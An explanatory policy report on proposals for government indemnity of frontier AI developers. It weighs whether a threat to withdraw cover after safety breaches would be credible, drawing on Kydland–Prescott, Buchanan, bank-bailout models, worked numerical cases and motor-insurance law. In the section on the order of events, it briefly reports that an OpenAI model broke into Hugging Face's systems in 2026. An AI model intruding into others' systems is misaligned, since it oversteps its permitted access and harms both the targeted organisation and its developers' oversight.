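# Withdrawing government indemnity from AI developers that break safety conditions, and whether the threat is credible

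## What a developer would lose: backstops, conditions and forfeiture

Under proposals for a government indemnity for AI developers, the state would promise to pay for catastrophic damage from advanced AI systems above the amount that the responsible company and its insurers can pay. The indemnity would cover the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In return, a developer would accept conditions, which might include passing outside audits, disclosing risks to the government, and following its own safety framework (written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models). A developer that broke the conditions would lose the protection, but the conditions would have little force unless developers believed this would happen.

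An *indemnity* is a promise to pay what another party owes to the people it has harmed. A *backstop* is a government promise to pay losses above the amount that developers and private insurers cover. The developer's *retention* is the first part of a loss, which it pays itself before any backstop applies. *Forfeiture* is the loss of some or all of the protection because the developer broke a condition attached to it. A statute has to specify whether, after a forfeiture, the state pays nothing, so that victims can collect only from the developer, or keeps paying victims and withdraws only the developer's protection.

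### Why a state might pay at all

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. A developer with $60 billion in assets would pay the same amount for a $600 billion disaster as for a $60 billion one. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) starts from that problem.

The largest developers are now big enough that only very large losses would exceed what they could pay. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, cites press reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. Valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because the share price would presumably collapse along with the firm's prospects. The same article mentions at least $518 billion in computing commitments over ten years, about 80 percent of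 them non-cancellable. A Wall Street Journal report from the same month, republished by the Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, is roughly right that the biggest developers can cover many liabilities themselves but that a major incident could overwhelm them.

Private insurance adds very little. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collects the figures. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, and specialist AI insurers offer at most $25–50 million per customer. Even a claim that falls well short of a catastrophe can exceed these amounts. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own balance sheet to settle a copyright lawsuit, five times OpenAI's reported cover. The OpenAI figure dates from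 October 2025, but the available cover still seems to fall short of demand. A year later, the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Journal that the big developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that no one sells it.

Insurers are reluctant to cover AI partly because insurance works by pooling roughly independent risks, and a defect in one widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. Many insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026.

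According to CSIS, the insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey dispute that this market needs help. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. That seems plausible for chatbot errors and copyright suits. It is less convincing for a correlated loss in the tens of billions, because private insurers covered nuclear accidents and large-scale terrorism only after a government agreed to pay for losses above a set level.

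There is also a fiscal argument. Trout holds that a government cannot credibly refuse to rescue a critical industry or to relieve disaster victims, so taxpayers carry the risk whether or not a statute admits it. A formal backstop at least lets the state charge for the promise and attach conditions to it. (The premise is awkward for anyone who also wants to threaten withdrawal.)

### Indemnity, liability cap and reinsurance

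People use "backstop" for several legal devices, and a developer would lose something different under each. Suppose an AI system causes $40 billion of harm, its developer has $60 billion in assets, and the developer's share under the scheme is $10 billion.

- Under a *liability cap*, a legal ceiling on what a firm can be made to pay for one event, the developer owes $10 billion and no more. The other $30 billion stays with the victims unless somebody else volunteers to pay it. If the developer forfeits the cap, it owes the full $40 billion, and victims can pursue it for the difference.
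- Under an indemnity, the developer owes $40 billion, pays $10 billion, and the state pays the remaining $30 billion on its behalf. If the developer forfeits the indemnity, it has to find the $30 billion itself.
- Under *reinsurance*, which is insurance for insurers, the state's promise runs to the developer's insurer. The developer has a private policy, and the state reimburses the insurer for claims above some threshold. Cancelling that promise hurts the insurer first. The developer notices when its insurer refuses a claim, raises the price or declines to renew.

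Trout prefers indemnity to reinsurance because indemnity lets the government act directly on the incentives of the firm that creates the risk, with no insurer in between.

The penalty for forfeiting indemnity is limited by what the developer owns. Let L be the loss, R the retention and W everything the developer owns, and leave private insurance aside. An indemnified developer pays the smaller of L and R, while one that has forfeited its indemnity pays the smaller of L and W. If R is below W, forfeiture costs the firm at most W − R. The penalty reaches that limit when the loss reaches W, so it does not grow any further across the larger disasters a backstop is meant to cover. In the example, it is $50 billion whether the disaster costs $60 billion or $600 billion.

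### The nuclear model

Most AI proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of compensation for a large commercial reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, gives matching figures for July 2025 in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

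| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The plant's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, billed after the accident | About $158 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in all |
| Surcharge on the pool | The same owners | Up to 5 percent more, for a total of about $16.3 billion |
| Above the cap | Congress decides | No set amount and no named source of funds |

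The protection in the bottom row is less generous than many summaries of the Act suggest. The operator of a large reactor can rely on the liability cap, but public money above it needs a decision by Congress under special procedures, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. An AI statute copied from this part of the law would protect developers automatically but leave victims of the worst disasters waiting for a vote. The pool would also take over six years to collect in full, because owners pay in no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year.

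Other parts of the Act work differently. For reactors below 100 megawatts, the federal government pays damages above the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million. For contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites, the department can indemnify the entire liability, currently up to $16.6 billion per accident. If a contractor violates safety rules, the government still pays victims, but the department can fine the contractor, and the contractor's employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowing and willful violations.

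It is hard to know how well any of this would hold up under strain, because no US accident has produced claims above the first layer. The largest set of claims, from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, came to about $71 million.

### What the AI proposals contain

Trout's 2024 paper has the most detailed design, the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Any developer training a model above a threshold of "effective compute" (computing operations multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency) would have to join and pay an indemnity fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the estimated risk. Nuclear indemnity fees, by contrast, were a fixed multiple of the plant's maximum power output, so an operator couldn't lower its fee by running the plant more carefully.

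The hard part is estimating the risk. A government agency would judge how bad various disasters would be, and a regular survey of experts, including developers, would supply the probabilities. To get honest answers, Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that pays respondents more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. Honesty is then a respondent's best strategy, provided they expect a large enough majority of the others to be honest too. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, since a lower estimate means a lower fee, but the agency could ignore a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee. Trout acknowledges that the mechanism needs more empirical testing.

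A developer that skipped the last survey could not train a new frontier model, and developers that colluded on their answers would face heavy fines. But the paper has no rule for withdrawing cover from a developer that joins, pays and then behaves dangerously. This is partly because the fee is supposed to encourage safety, as conditions do elsewhere. However, the agency would fix the fee scale for a period, perhaps a year, and the program has no provision for a developer that drops a safeguard after paying.

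CSIS more cautiously proposes that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents, because nobody can size a backstop sensibly without loss data. Federal money would cover losses above the layer that industry pays for, so that developers and insurers keep a stake in preventing them. The statute would define in advance which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be, and which official certifies the event. The paper is inconsistent about the form of the backstop. It first describes federal reinsurance like the program for terrorism, but later prefers Price-Anderson as the template. Anyone planning to use forfeiture has to settle which form applies, because reinsurance is a promise from the state to the insurer, and the developer cannot forfeit a promise made to someone else.

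The third version comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a coalition that includes staff of insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. The coalition is led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so has an interest in the subject. The paper suggests a tower of insurance for AI catastrophes, in which the private sector bears the first layers of loss and the government absorbs the excess. It says the government could ask for security requirements, transparency mandates or premium contributions in return. It also discusses a mutual insurer, owned by the frontier developers, that would cover its members against catastrophe.

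A drafter should not treat the numbers attached to this sketch as a worked-out estimate of what AI would need. CSIS says the coalition proposed an AI version with about $500 million in private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But in its own discussion of backstops, the coalition uses the figures of about $500 million and $13 billion to describe the nuclear scheme, and the diagram of the AI tower has a note that its proportions are illustrative.

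Neither CSIS nor the coalition explains what would happen to a developer that accepted its backstop and then broke a condition. The omission is strange because private insurers have long had an answer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists refusing to pay claims when a customer violates the policy terms among insurers' standard tools. Under some state bills on AI liability, a developer would also lose a legal advantage through misconduct, though that advantage is a defense in court and involves no public money.

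No government appears to have enacted an indemnity for AI developers. News coverage from October to early December 2026 contains no report of one, but the coverage is mostly American, so it is decent evidence for the United States and weaker evidence for elsewhere. Trump administration officials instead want to hold developers financially responsible under existing law, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) lists the legislative ideas in circulation in December as testing mandates, independent evaluations and an industry self-regulator. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expected any strong standalone AI bill to face a presidential veto, even after the Democrats' large gains in the November elections. China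 has moved partway toward public support. Its March 2026 guidelines call for a national risk-reserve system to back insurance in priority technologies, including AI. As CSIS describes it, that system supports insurance products and does not promise to pay what a developer owes.

### Compulsory and optional cover

Trout's program is compulsory, so if an agency withdrew a developer's indemnity, the developer would have to stop training large models. The financial loss would hardly matter by comparison. An official who would hesitate to shut down a leading AI company would hesitate just as much to cancel its indemnity. Withdrawal might block only new models, because Trout attaches the fee to training runs. His paper leaves open what happens to models already in use.

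If cover is optional, a developer that loses it can keep operating without it. That might not hurt much, because every frontier developer operates without it now. OpenAI trains and sells models with a reported few hundred million dollars of cover against claims in the billions. Forfeiture would put a developer back in that position, perhaps at a disadvantage to rivals that kept their protection. The loss would hurt more if customers and lenders came to insist on cover, as they might once it existed. CSIS describes a case that depended on such a requirement. In 2012 the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off their liability insurance. This worked because nearly every major oil port requires the insurance before a ship may dock.

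### The order of events

Forfeiture is the last of several steps, and a government can lose its nerve or its evidence at any of them.

1. The state sets the conditions, and the developer accepts them in exchange for protection.
2. The developer breaks a condition, for example by skipping a test that its safety framework requires.
3. Somebody discovers the breach: an auditor, an employee, a regulator or an investigator.
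4. A disaster happens, which the breach may or may not have caused.
5. The state either enforces the forfeiture or grants a *waiver*, an official decision to excuse the breach and leave the coverage in place.

If the state discovers a breach before a disaster, it can end coverage for future models while nobody is waiting for compensation, but after a disaster it is deciding about money that injured people already need. Investigators may not know at first which developer's conditions to check. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. According to CSIS, OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the intruder was one of its own models.

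## Working out whether the government would carry out the threat

Before a disaster, a government has good reason to announce that it will withdraw indemnity from any developer that breaks the safety conditions, because a developer that believes the announcement will take more care. After a disaster, more care can no longer prevent the harm, and the government faces injured people, a large bill and a company it may want to keep in business. Economists call a policy *time-inconsistent* when it is best to announce in advance but no longer best to carry out when the time comes. The *credibility* of a threat is the probability that its targets assign to the government carrying it out.

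### Why a sensible government abandons its own threat

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the standard account of the problem. It shows that a government can do badly by choosing the best action at each moment, even if it knows how the economy works and has a fixed goal that everyone shares.

Their proof needs only two periods. Let S be how well society does, π₁ and π₂ the government's decisions in the two periods, and x₁ and x₂ the decisions of everyone else. People look ahead, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂) depends on what they expect the government to do later. Their second decision is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). By the second period x₁ is history, and a government doing its best from there chooses π₂ so that

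∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could bind itself in advance would add a third term to the left-hand side before setting the total to zero:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

For an AI backstop, x₁ is the care a developer takes before a disaster and π₂ is how harshly the state treats a breach afterwards. The third term is the extra care a developer takes because it expects harsh treatment, multiplied by the value of that care to society. Officials deciding after the disaster leave this term out because they can no longer change how careful the developer was. The two policies coincide only if the expected treatment has no effect on care, or if extra care has no value to society.

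Kydland and Prescott use the example of a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once houses are built, the best course is to pay for dams and levees. People who understand this build houses there, and the army engineers then build the levees. If the government really would refuse protection, nobody would move in, so it would never have to refuse. Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building there would also solve the problem. The AI equivalent is to stop a developer from deploying an untested model, which doesn't depend on anyone believing that the government would withdraw indemnity.

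The officials in the model consider the entire future when they choose, so the problem can arise without weak or short-sighted politicians. Kydland and Prescott argue that it arises because nothing makes later officials consider how expectations about them affected people's earlier decisions. A developer needs only a rough idea of how governments behave after disasters, not a perfect forecast of policy.

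Governments keep some time-inconsistent promises. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but few people would propose abolishing patents for that reason. Kydland and Prescott use patents to show that people can judge a rule by its effects over time. Patents offer only limited reassurance about forfeiture, though, because an inventor holds a legal right and will sue to defend it. The people who gain when a government carries out a threat are mostly potential victims of some later accident, who don't know that they would be the ones harmed.

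### The helper who cannot refuse

The economist James Buchanan described a closely related problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in the Independent Review in 2025). A helper decides whether to give aid, and a recipient decides whether to make an effort. In the active form of the dilemma, the helper prefers to give whatever the recipient does. In the passive form, the helper prefers to give only if the recipient makes no effort and would suffer without aid. A recipient who understands the helper's preferences stops making an effort.

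An AI backstop looks like the passive form. The government would prefer a careful developer and no disaster to pay for, but it would rather pay than abandon the injured. In Buchanan's case, the careless person is also the needy one, so refusing aid at least leaves the loss with the person who caused it. In an AI disaster, the developer is careless and other people are hurt, so refusing to pay punishes bystanders and is harder to defend. But because these are separate parties, the state could in principle help the injured without helping the developer.

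Buchanan thought the helper needed what he called strategic courage, and an article on the history of the idea in ProMarket treats courage and individual responsibility as the center of his argument. A minister with hospitals full of victims would find that courage hard to summon. His other remedy looks more useful to someone drafting a statute. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, describe it as setting up institutions that keep the helper from being personally involved. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* cites an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s as evidence that private rules can reduce the problem. But a private charity can turn an applicant away in the hope that somebody else will help, which a national government facing a catastrophe usually can't do.

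### What the bank-rescue models add

Economists have analysed this kind of threat in most detail for banking, because governments keep promising not to rescue banks and then rescuing them. Three useful models disagree about what makes a rescue tempting.

Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, start with two equal banks, each of which lends to one of two industries. They assume that bankers run bank assets better than outside investors do, and that owners run a bank honestly only if they keep a large enough share of its profits. If one bank fails, the regulator sells it to the other and nothing much is lost. If both fail, only outsiders are left to buy. The regulator then compares two costs:

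- Closing the banks loses α₁Δ per bank, where Δ is the return that outsiders fail to earn and α₁ is the chance that the investment would have succeeded.
- Rescuing them costs ap per bank, where p is the sale price the regulator gives up and a is the cost of raising each unit of public money at short notice.

The government rescues both banks when α₁Δ is greater than ap. Banks foresee this, and if the rescue is generous enough, they lend to the same industry so that they fail together, which makes joint failures more common. If one bank in the model is much larger, it prefers to lend to a different industry, because it can buy the small bank cheaply if the small bank fails. The small bank can't expect to buy the large one, and it gains by lending to the same industry as the large bank. As evidence, the paper cites Jain and Gupta, who found that regional US banks had followed 24 large banks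 into lending to poor countries before the debt crisis of the early 1980s.

This suggests that the threat is more believable against a single AI developer that broke a condition its rivals kept, because a rival could hire its staff, take over its data centers and serve its customers. If every leading developer skipped the same test, no compliant rival could take over the business. A small developer might therefore be less likely to lose its indemnity if it skips a test that a market leader also skips than if it is the only one to skip it.

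The model also allows a milder punishment, in which the regulator keeps the bank open but takes part of the owners' shares. This may be enough to remove the reward for failing together, but owners left with too little stop running the bank well. A government might be able to take only a small share of an AI company, because its most valuable people can leave for a competitor.

This model assumes that the state insures depositors in full, whether or not it rescues their bank. The state is still tempted to rescue the bank even though depositors would be paid anyway, so compensating the victims of an AI disaster would remove only part of the government's difficulty in carrying out its threat.

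*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) traces the problem to the way banks are rescued. In its model, the central bank helps banks that are short of cash by lowering interest rates, which affects the whole economy and also finances bad projects. Much of the damage is the same whether one bank needs help or fifty do, so the central bank acts only when enough banks are in trouble. This makes it "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles," since a cautious bank earns less for no benefit. Splitting large banks into smaller ones achieves nothing in the model, because the trouble comes from many banks gambling at once.

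This argument applies less to AI. An agency can excuse one developer without changing interest rates for a whole country, so the fixed cost of a rescue should be smaller. Some fixed cost remains, though. Farhi and Tirole point out that a rescue also reduces the authorities' future credibility. Most of that loss would probably come with the first waiver, so a government that has excused one developer has less to lose by excusing the next two.

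Farhi and Tirole also differ from Acharya and Yorulmazer on whether a rival can take over a failed bank. In Farhi and Tirole's model a bank's managers are indispensable, so a healthy bank is no better than anyone else at running a failed one. The more an AI company's value depends on one team that would not work for a competitor, the less the government can rely on other developers to take over. Data centers and model weights can change hands, so Acharya and Yorulmazer's model seems closer to AI, but nobody has tested a transfer of that size.

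The third model comes from *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013). In it, costly bankruptcy is part of the best private contract because it gives managers a reason to work hard. A government that could commit itself would leave these contracts alone. Without commitment, even a benevolent government buys up the debt of firms in distress and renegotiates with their managers, which weakens the incentive. In an earlier draft, Chari and Kehoe (2009) add that the temptation to intervene is stronger for a government than for private lenders, because a government also cares about fire sales, in which many firms sell assets at once and drive down prices.

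Chari and Kehoe's remedies apply before the crisis. They find that limiting a firm's debt relative to its value can remove the government's reason to rescue it. In the published version, Chari and Kehoe (2016), they add a tax on size. They also find there that a legal power to rewrite a failing firm's contracts improves on a plain bailout but isn't sufficient. An AI developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed computing commitments has something much like debt, and its suppliers would be among those asking for a rescue. Rules that limit such commitments, or that make the developer hold more assets, would do more to make the threat credible than sterner wording would.

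None of the three models includes a broken safety rule, a dispute over who broke it, or a third party injured by the firm's product. They are good evidence about a government's temptation to save a firm, but provide little evidence about how it would weigh the interests of victims.

### The decision rule and an invented case

The government's choice after a disaster can be written as one comparison. Suppose the statute provides for *simple withdrawal*, in which the state pays nothing after a forfeiture and victims can collect only from the developer. As before, L is the loss, R the developer's retention and W everything the developer owns. Let D be the value of future deterrence, meaning better behavior by developers from now on. Let k be the weight the government gives to a dollar of unpaid harm compared with a dollar of public money, F what the firm's survival is worth to it, and C the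 cost of litigation. When the loss exceeds the developer's assets, the government enforces only if

(L − R) + D > k(L − W) + F + C.

The government would weigh the money saved and the deterrence gained by withdrawing indemnity against the harm of leaving victims unpaid, losing the firm and fighting it in court.

Suppose an AI system causes $200 billion in harm. Its developer has $50 billion in assets and a retention of $10 billion, and it broke a safety condition. The example assumes zero litigation costs, which makes enforcement look more attractive than it would be in practice, since a real developer would fight for years.

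- Withdrawal saves the state 190 and buys deterrence worth 30, for a total of 220.
- The developer's 50 goes to the victims and 150 of harm stays unpaid. The government weighs this at 1.5, which makes 225.
- The firm is destroyed, and it was worth 60 to the government. The costs come to 285.

Since 220 is less than 285, the government does not carry out the threat. This result depends heavily on the weight of 1.5. A government might choose that weight because unpaid victims lose homes and medical care, or because they vote. Changing one number at a time shows which assumptions affect the result.

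| Change to the invented case | Saving plus deterrence | Costs | Enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 285 | No |
| The firm is worth nothing to the government | 220 | 225 | No |
| The developer owns 30 instead of 50 | 220 | 315 | No |
| Unpaid harm has a weight of 1 | 220 | 210 | Yes |
| Harm is 60 instead of 200 | 80 | 75 | Yes |
| Future deterrence is worth 100 | 290 | 285 | Yes |

The government would not withdraw indemnity even from a worthless firm, because the losses of unpaid victims alone outweigh everything it would gain. But it would carry out the threat if it valued a victim's dollar at less than about 1.07 times a taxpayer's dollar, so an official who counted the two equally would enforce. A government might also do so if most of the victims lived abroad and it cared less about them.

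In the case, a dollar of public money costs the economy exactly a dollar, but raising $190 billion quickly would require borrowing or taxes that do further economic damage. If each public dollar cost the economy more than about $1.34, the government would carry out the threat. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, there are also fewer rescues where public money is expensive. A threat from a heavily indebted state may therefore be more believable than the same threat from a rich one.

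Among disasters large enough to exhaust the developer's assets, the government has less reason to carry out the threat as the harm grows. Each extra billion of harm adds a billion to what the state saves by refusing to pay, but 1.5 billion to the weighted cost of unpaid victims. With the other numbers fixed, the government enforces only when the harm is below 70 billion. A backstop is meant for disasters far larger than that, so the threat of simple withdrawal is weakest in the events for which the state has promised to pay.

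### What the developer does beforehand

A developer can do the same arithmetic. Suppose, in the same invented case, that a safety test would cut the chance of the disaster from 5 percent to 2 percent and the delay would cost the developer 1. The test is well worth it for society because it reduces expected harm by 6.

A developer that runs the test pays 1 for the delay and expects to pay 0.2 in damages (2 percent of its retention of 10), for a total of 1.2. If it skips the test, it expects to pay 0.5 if the government always grants a waiver and 2.5 (5 percent of everything it owns) if the government always enforces. So the developer runs the test if it expects enforcement, but not if it expects a waiver.

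The threat can work even if the developer isn't certain that the government would carry it out. The expected cost of skipping the test is 0.5 plus 2 times the threat's credibility, which equals 1.2 when credibility is 35 percent. The developer runs the test if credibility is higher than that. If investigators would find only half of such breaches, the required credibility doubles to 70 percent.

A developer can also raise the government's cost of enforcement. It can pay out its cash to shareholders, which would leave more harm uncompensated. In the table, lowering the developer's assets from 50 to 30 raised the cost of enforcement by 30, and it would also reduce what the developer had to lose. A capital requirement would prevent this. The developer can also make itself harder to replace, or commit the same breach as its rivals, as the small banks did when they copied the large ones.

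### Is Trout right that governments cannot refuse?

Trout asserts that a government cannot credibly refuse to help a critical sector or disaster victims, but he does not model this. He builds a fiscal argument on this premise and excludes existential risks from it, because a government could not pay for those either.

The invented case gives good support to the claim about victims for any large disaster in which the government gives uncompensated harm even slightly more weight than public money. The claim is weakest where the harm barely exceeds the developer's assets or where the state cannot easily borrow.

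Trout's claim about critical sectors is true of a sector as a whole, but it doesn't extend to every firm in it. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, the regulator preserves the banking sector by selling a failed bank to a surviving one, and the failed bank's owners get nothing. A government could likewise believe that the country must have advanced AI and still let one developer fail. Trout's claim applies to a single company only when that company has no adequate substitute, or when all the substitutes are in trouble too.

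"Cannot" is also stronger than necessary for the argument. A threat with 40 percent credibility works on the developer described above, even though the government would then be more likely to back down than to carry it out. Trout's premise does rule out relying on simple withdrawal as the main source of discipline for most large disasters, and his own program relies on fees instead.

### Reputation, anger and wanting to look tough

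The usual reply is that governments deal with the same companies repeatedly and have a reputation to protect. According to Farhi and Tirole, in the best outcome of a 2010 version of Chari and Kehoe's model, the government avoids rescues because it fears that a single one would send everyone into the worst outcome. In the invented case, reputation alone would change the result only if future deterrence were worth more than 95, and the assumed value is 30.

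That is a high bar, partly because the people deciding may not be in office when the benefit arrives. Suppose the 30 stands for better behavior worth 3 a year, forever, discounted at 10 percent a year. An official who counts only the next four years would value it at about 9.5. Acharya and Yorulmazer warn that short horizons can lead regulators to rescue banks even when a rescue isn't the best choice after the fact. They also cite research linking delays in announcing bank failures to elections in 21 emerging markets.

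Concern for its reputation can also discourage an agency from carrying out the threat. If the agency approved a developer's safety framework and passed the developer in audits, declaring a breach would draw attention to its own failure. The agency can act more easily if a different body gave the approval.

Concern for its reputation should be enough to make the government carry out the threat when breaches are frequent and punishing each one does little harm, as with late reports or skipped tests that hurt nobody. AI catastrophes will hopefully be too rare for the government to build a record of withdrawing cover after them. Consistently punishing small breaches would make the threat somewhat more credible, but a developer would be right to suspect that a government willing to withdraw cover over a late report might hesitate if doing so left $150 billion of harm uncompensated.

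Public anger is more promising because it arrives when the government has to decide. After a disaster that a company could have prevented, voters may want to see the company ruined, and a politician who lets that happen gains support. This lowers the value of F and could make it negative. In the invented case, F would have to fall from 60 to below −5 for the government to carry out the threat, so destroying the firm would have to count as a small benefit in itself. That seems possible if the company is hated and has competent rivals, but much less likely if hospitals and the military depend on its models.

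Under simple withdrawal, the government has to punish the developer and also leave victims unpaid, and anger at the developer does not make people accept unpaid victims. Anger is enough for the government to carry out the threat when the developer's assets cover most of the harm or when victims are paid from another source. Anger also fades, and if the forfeiture takes five years of litigation, the officials in office at the end will face different public pressures.

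Sometimes a government wants to appear tough for reasons that have little to do with AI. It may be threatening banks or drug companies with similar penalties, or it may be newly elected and want to show that technology firms don't control it. Enforcement helps its reputation most when companies are unsure whether it carries out its threats, because a single case then changes what many of them expect. Another case adds little if the government already has a long record of toughness, and after a long record of waivers it would take several cases to change expectations much.

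A government that wants to look tough would be sensible to withdraw indemnity over a breach that has caused no disaster, when doing so has few bad consequences. After a catastrophe, it may still want to look tough but be unwilling to accept the consequences of withdrawal. Officials can announce a forfeiture in the first week and quietly settle later, and if they did so last time, developers will have noticed.

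Together, these forces can lead the government to enforce even when each is too weak alone. If the deterrence in the invented case were worth 60 and public anger reduced the firm's value to the government from 60 to 20, the government would compare 250 with 245 and narrowly choose to enforce. If litigation cost more than 5, it would back down again.

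## Paying victims when the developer loses its protection

A developer can pay no more than it owns, so if the state simply withdraws the indemnity, most of the money it saves comes out of the victims' compensation. Suppose a disaster causes $200 billion of harm, and the developer owns $50 billion and would have to pay the first $10 billion even with the indemnity. Withdrawing the indemnity saves the state $190 billion. The developer pays $40 billion of that, and the victims go without the other $150 billion. If the harm were $300 billion, the state would save another $100 billion, all of it at the victims' expense.

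Leaving victims unpaid adds nothing to deterrence. A developer deciding whether to skip a safety test stands to lose the same 50 whether or not the people it injures are paid. The alternative is *victim-protecting forfeiture*, in which the state still pays victims and only the developer loses its protection.

### The invented case with victims paid

Suppose the statute works this way and everything else stays the same. If the government enforces, the developer's 50 goes toward the harm and the state pays the other 150, instead of the 190 it would pay after a waiver. Enforcement saves the state 40 and adds deterrence worth 30, for a total benefit of 70. That exceeds the 60 the government loses from losing the firm, so it enforces. Victims receive the full 200 either way, so the weight the government puts on unpaid harm no longer affects the decision.

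For any loss larger than the developer's assets, the government enforces if

(W − R) + D > F + C.

As before, W − R is what the developer loses by forfeiture, D is the deterrence gained, F is the firm's value to the government, and C is the cost of litigation. The comparison no longer depends on the size of the disaster.

| Harm | Simple withdrawal: benefits against costs | Enforces? | Victim-protecting forfeiture: benefits against costs | Enforces? |
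|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 against 75 | Yes | 70 against 60 | Yes |
| 200 | 220 against 285 | No | 70 against 60 | Yes |
| 600 | 620 against 885 | No | 70 against 60 | Yes |

The margin is only 10, so the result reverses if the firm is worth more than 70 to the government, if litigation costs more than 10, or if deterrence is worth less than 20. The last condition is a real concern because an official with a short time horizon might value deterrence at only 9.5 and would then grant a waiver. Public anger at the company makes a waiver less attractive, as does a high economic cost of public money. If each public dollar cost the economy $1.25, the saving of 40 would be worth 50.

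Paying victims lets the government punish the developer without abandoning injured people, but the government may still back down to avoid losing the firm.

The developer loses 50 under either kind of forfeiture, so it still runs the safety test if it thinks there is at least a 35 percent chance that the threat is real. In this example, a scheme that always pays victims is therefore as harsh on the developer as simple withdrawal, although some people will suspect it is softer. The developer also has more reason to believe the threat.

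Under a statute that only caps liability, by contrast, victims gain when the developer loses the cap. With the same numbers, they could collect 50 from the developer instead of 10. Victims would then support the government in removing the cap, but 150 of the harm would still go uncompensated unless the state added its own money.

### Separating the victim's claim from the developer's

Under an ordinary liability policy, the insurer can refuse to pay if the policyholder lied to it or broke a condition. The victim then has to sue the policyholder, who may own very little. Legislatures can avoid this by giving the victim a separate claim against whoever pays, so that the payer can't use the policyholder's breach to refuse the victim, though it can still use it to refuse the policyholder.

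In an AI statute, the separation would need three rules:

1. Anyone whom a covered model harms has a right to payment from the state, and the right comes from the statute itself and not from the developer's agreement with the state.
2. The developer has its own right to protection, on condition that it keeps to the safety rules.
3. If the developer breaks a condition, only its own right ends. The state pays the victims and acquires a claim on the developer for what it has paid.

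Separate claims also remove a reason for victims to hide evidence. Under simple withdrawal, victims would have to show that the developer was careless enough to owe them damages, but not so careless that it had broken the conditions of its indemnity. A victim's lawyer who found proof of a skipped test would have a reason to withhold it. If the state pays regardless, victims can give investigators everything they find.

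### How motor insurance does it

Countries that require drivers to carry insurance have long had to separate the victim's right to payment from the driver's right to cover, because drivers lie on application forms and their victims had no part in the lie. Under section 151(5) of the UK's *Road Traffic Act 1988*, once a victim has won a judgment against the driver, the insurer must pay even if it is entitled to cancel the policy or has already done so. Section 151(7) then lets the insurer recover from its policyholder any amount it paid beyond what it would have owed under the policy alone. If the policy did not cover the driver, section 151(8) gives the insurer a claim against the driver, or against a policyholder who caused or permitted the driving.

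A commentary in the legal database i-law describes the same order of events for restrictive policy terms. The insurer cannot use such a term to refuse to pay the victim, but it can rely on the term afterward to seek reimbursement from the policyholder. Insurers do seek reimbursement, as in the Scottish case *Ian Whyte against David Arthur* (Court of Session, 2025). UK Insurance had settled the claim of the person who sued and was then seeking repayment from a passenger in the vehicle, because the policy was in her name.

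European Union law has a similar rule that covers safety breaches directly. A 1984 directive required member states to stop insurers from using certain exclusions against victims, including exclusions for unlicensed drivers and for vehicles that break technical safety requirements. The exclusion for unsafe vehicles is the closest thing in motor law to a safety condition on an AI developer. According to the directive's preamble, the effects of such exclusions should be "limited to the relationship between the insurer and the person responsible for the accident."

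The directive listed specific exclusions, which left open what should happen if the whole policy was invalid from the start. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with that question in *Asunto C-287/16* (2017), usually called *Fidelidade* after the Portuguese insurer involved. The lawyer Nicholas Bevan (2017) explains that the dispute arose when a Swiss compensation body that had paid out after an accident sought repayment from Portugal's guarantee fund and the vehicle's owner, who replied that Fidelidade's policy covered the claim. Fidelidade argued that the policy was void under Portuguese law because the policyholder had made false statements about who owned the vehicle and who usually drove it.

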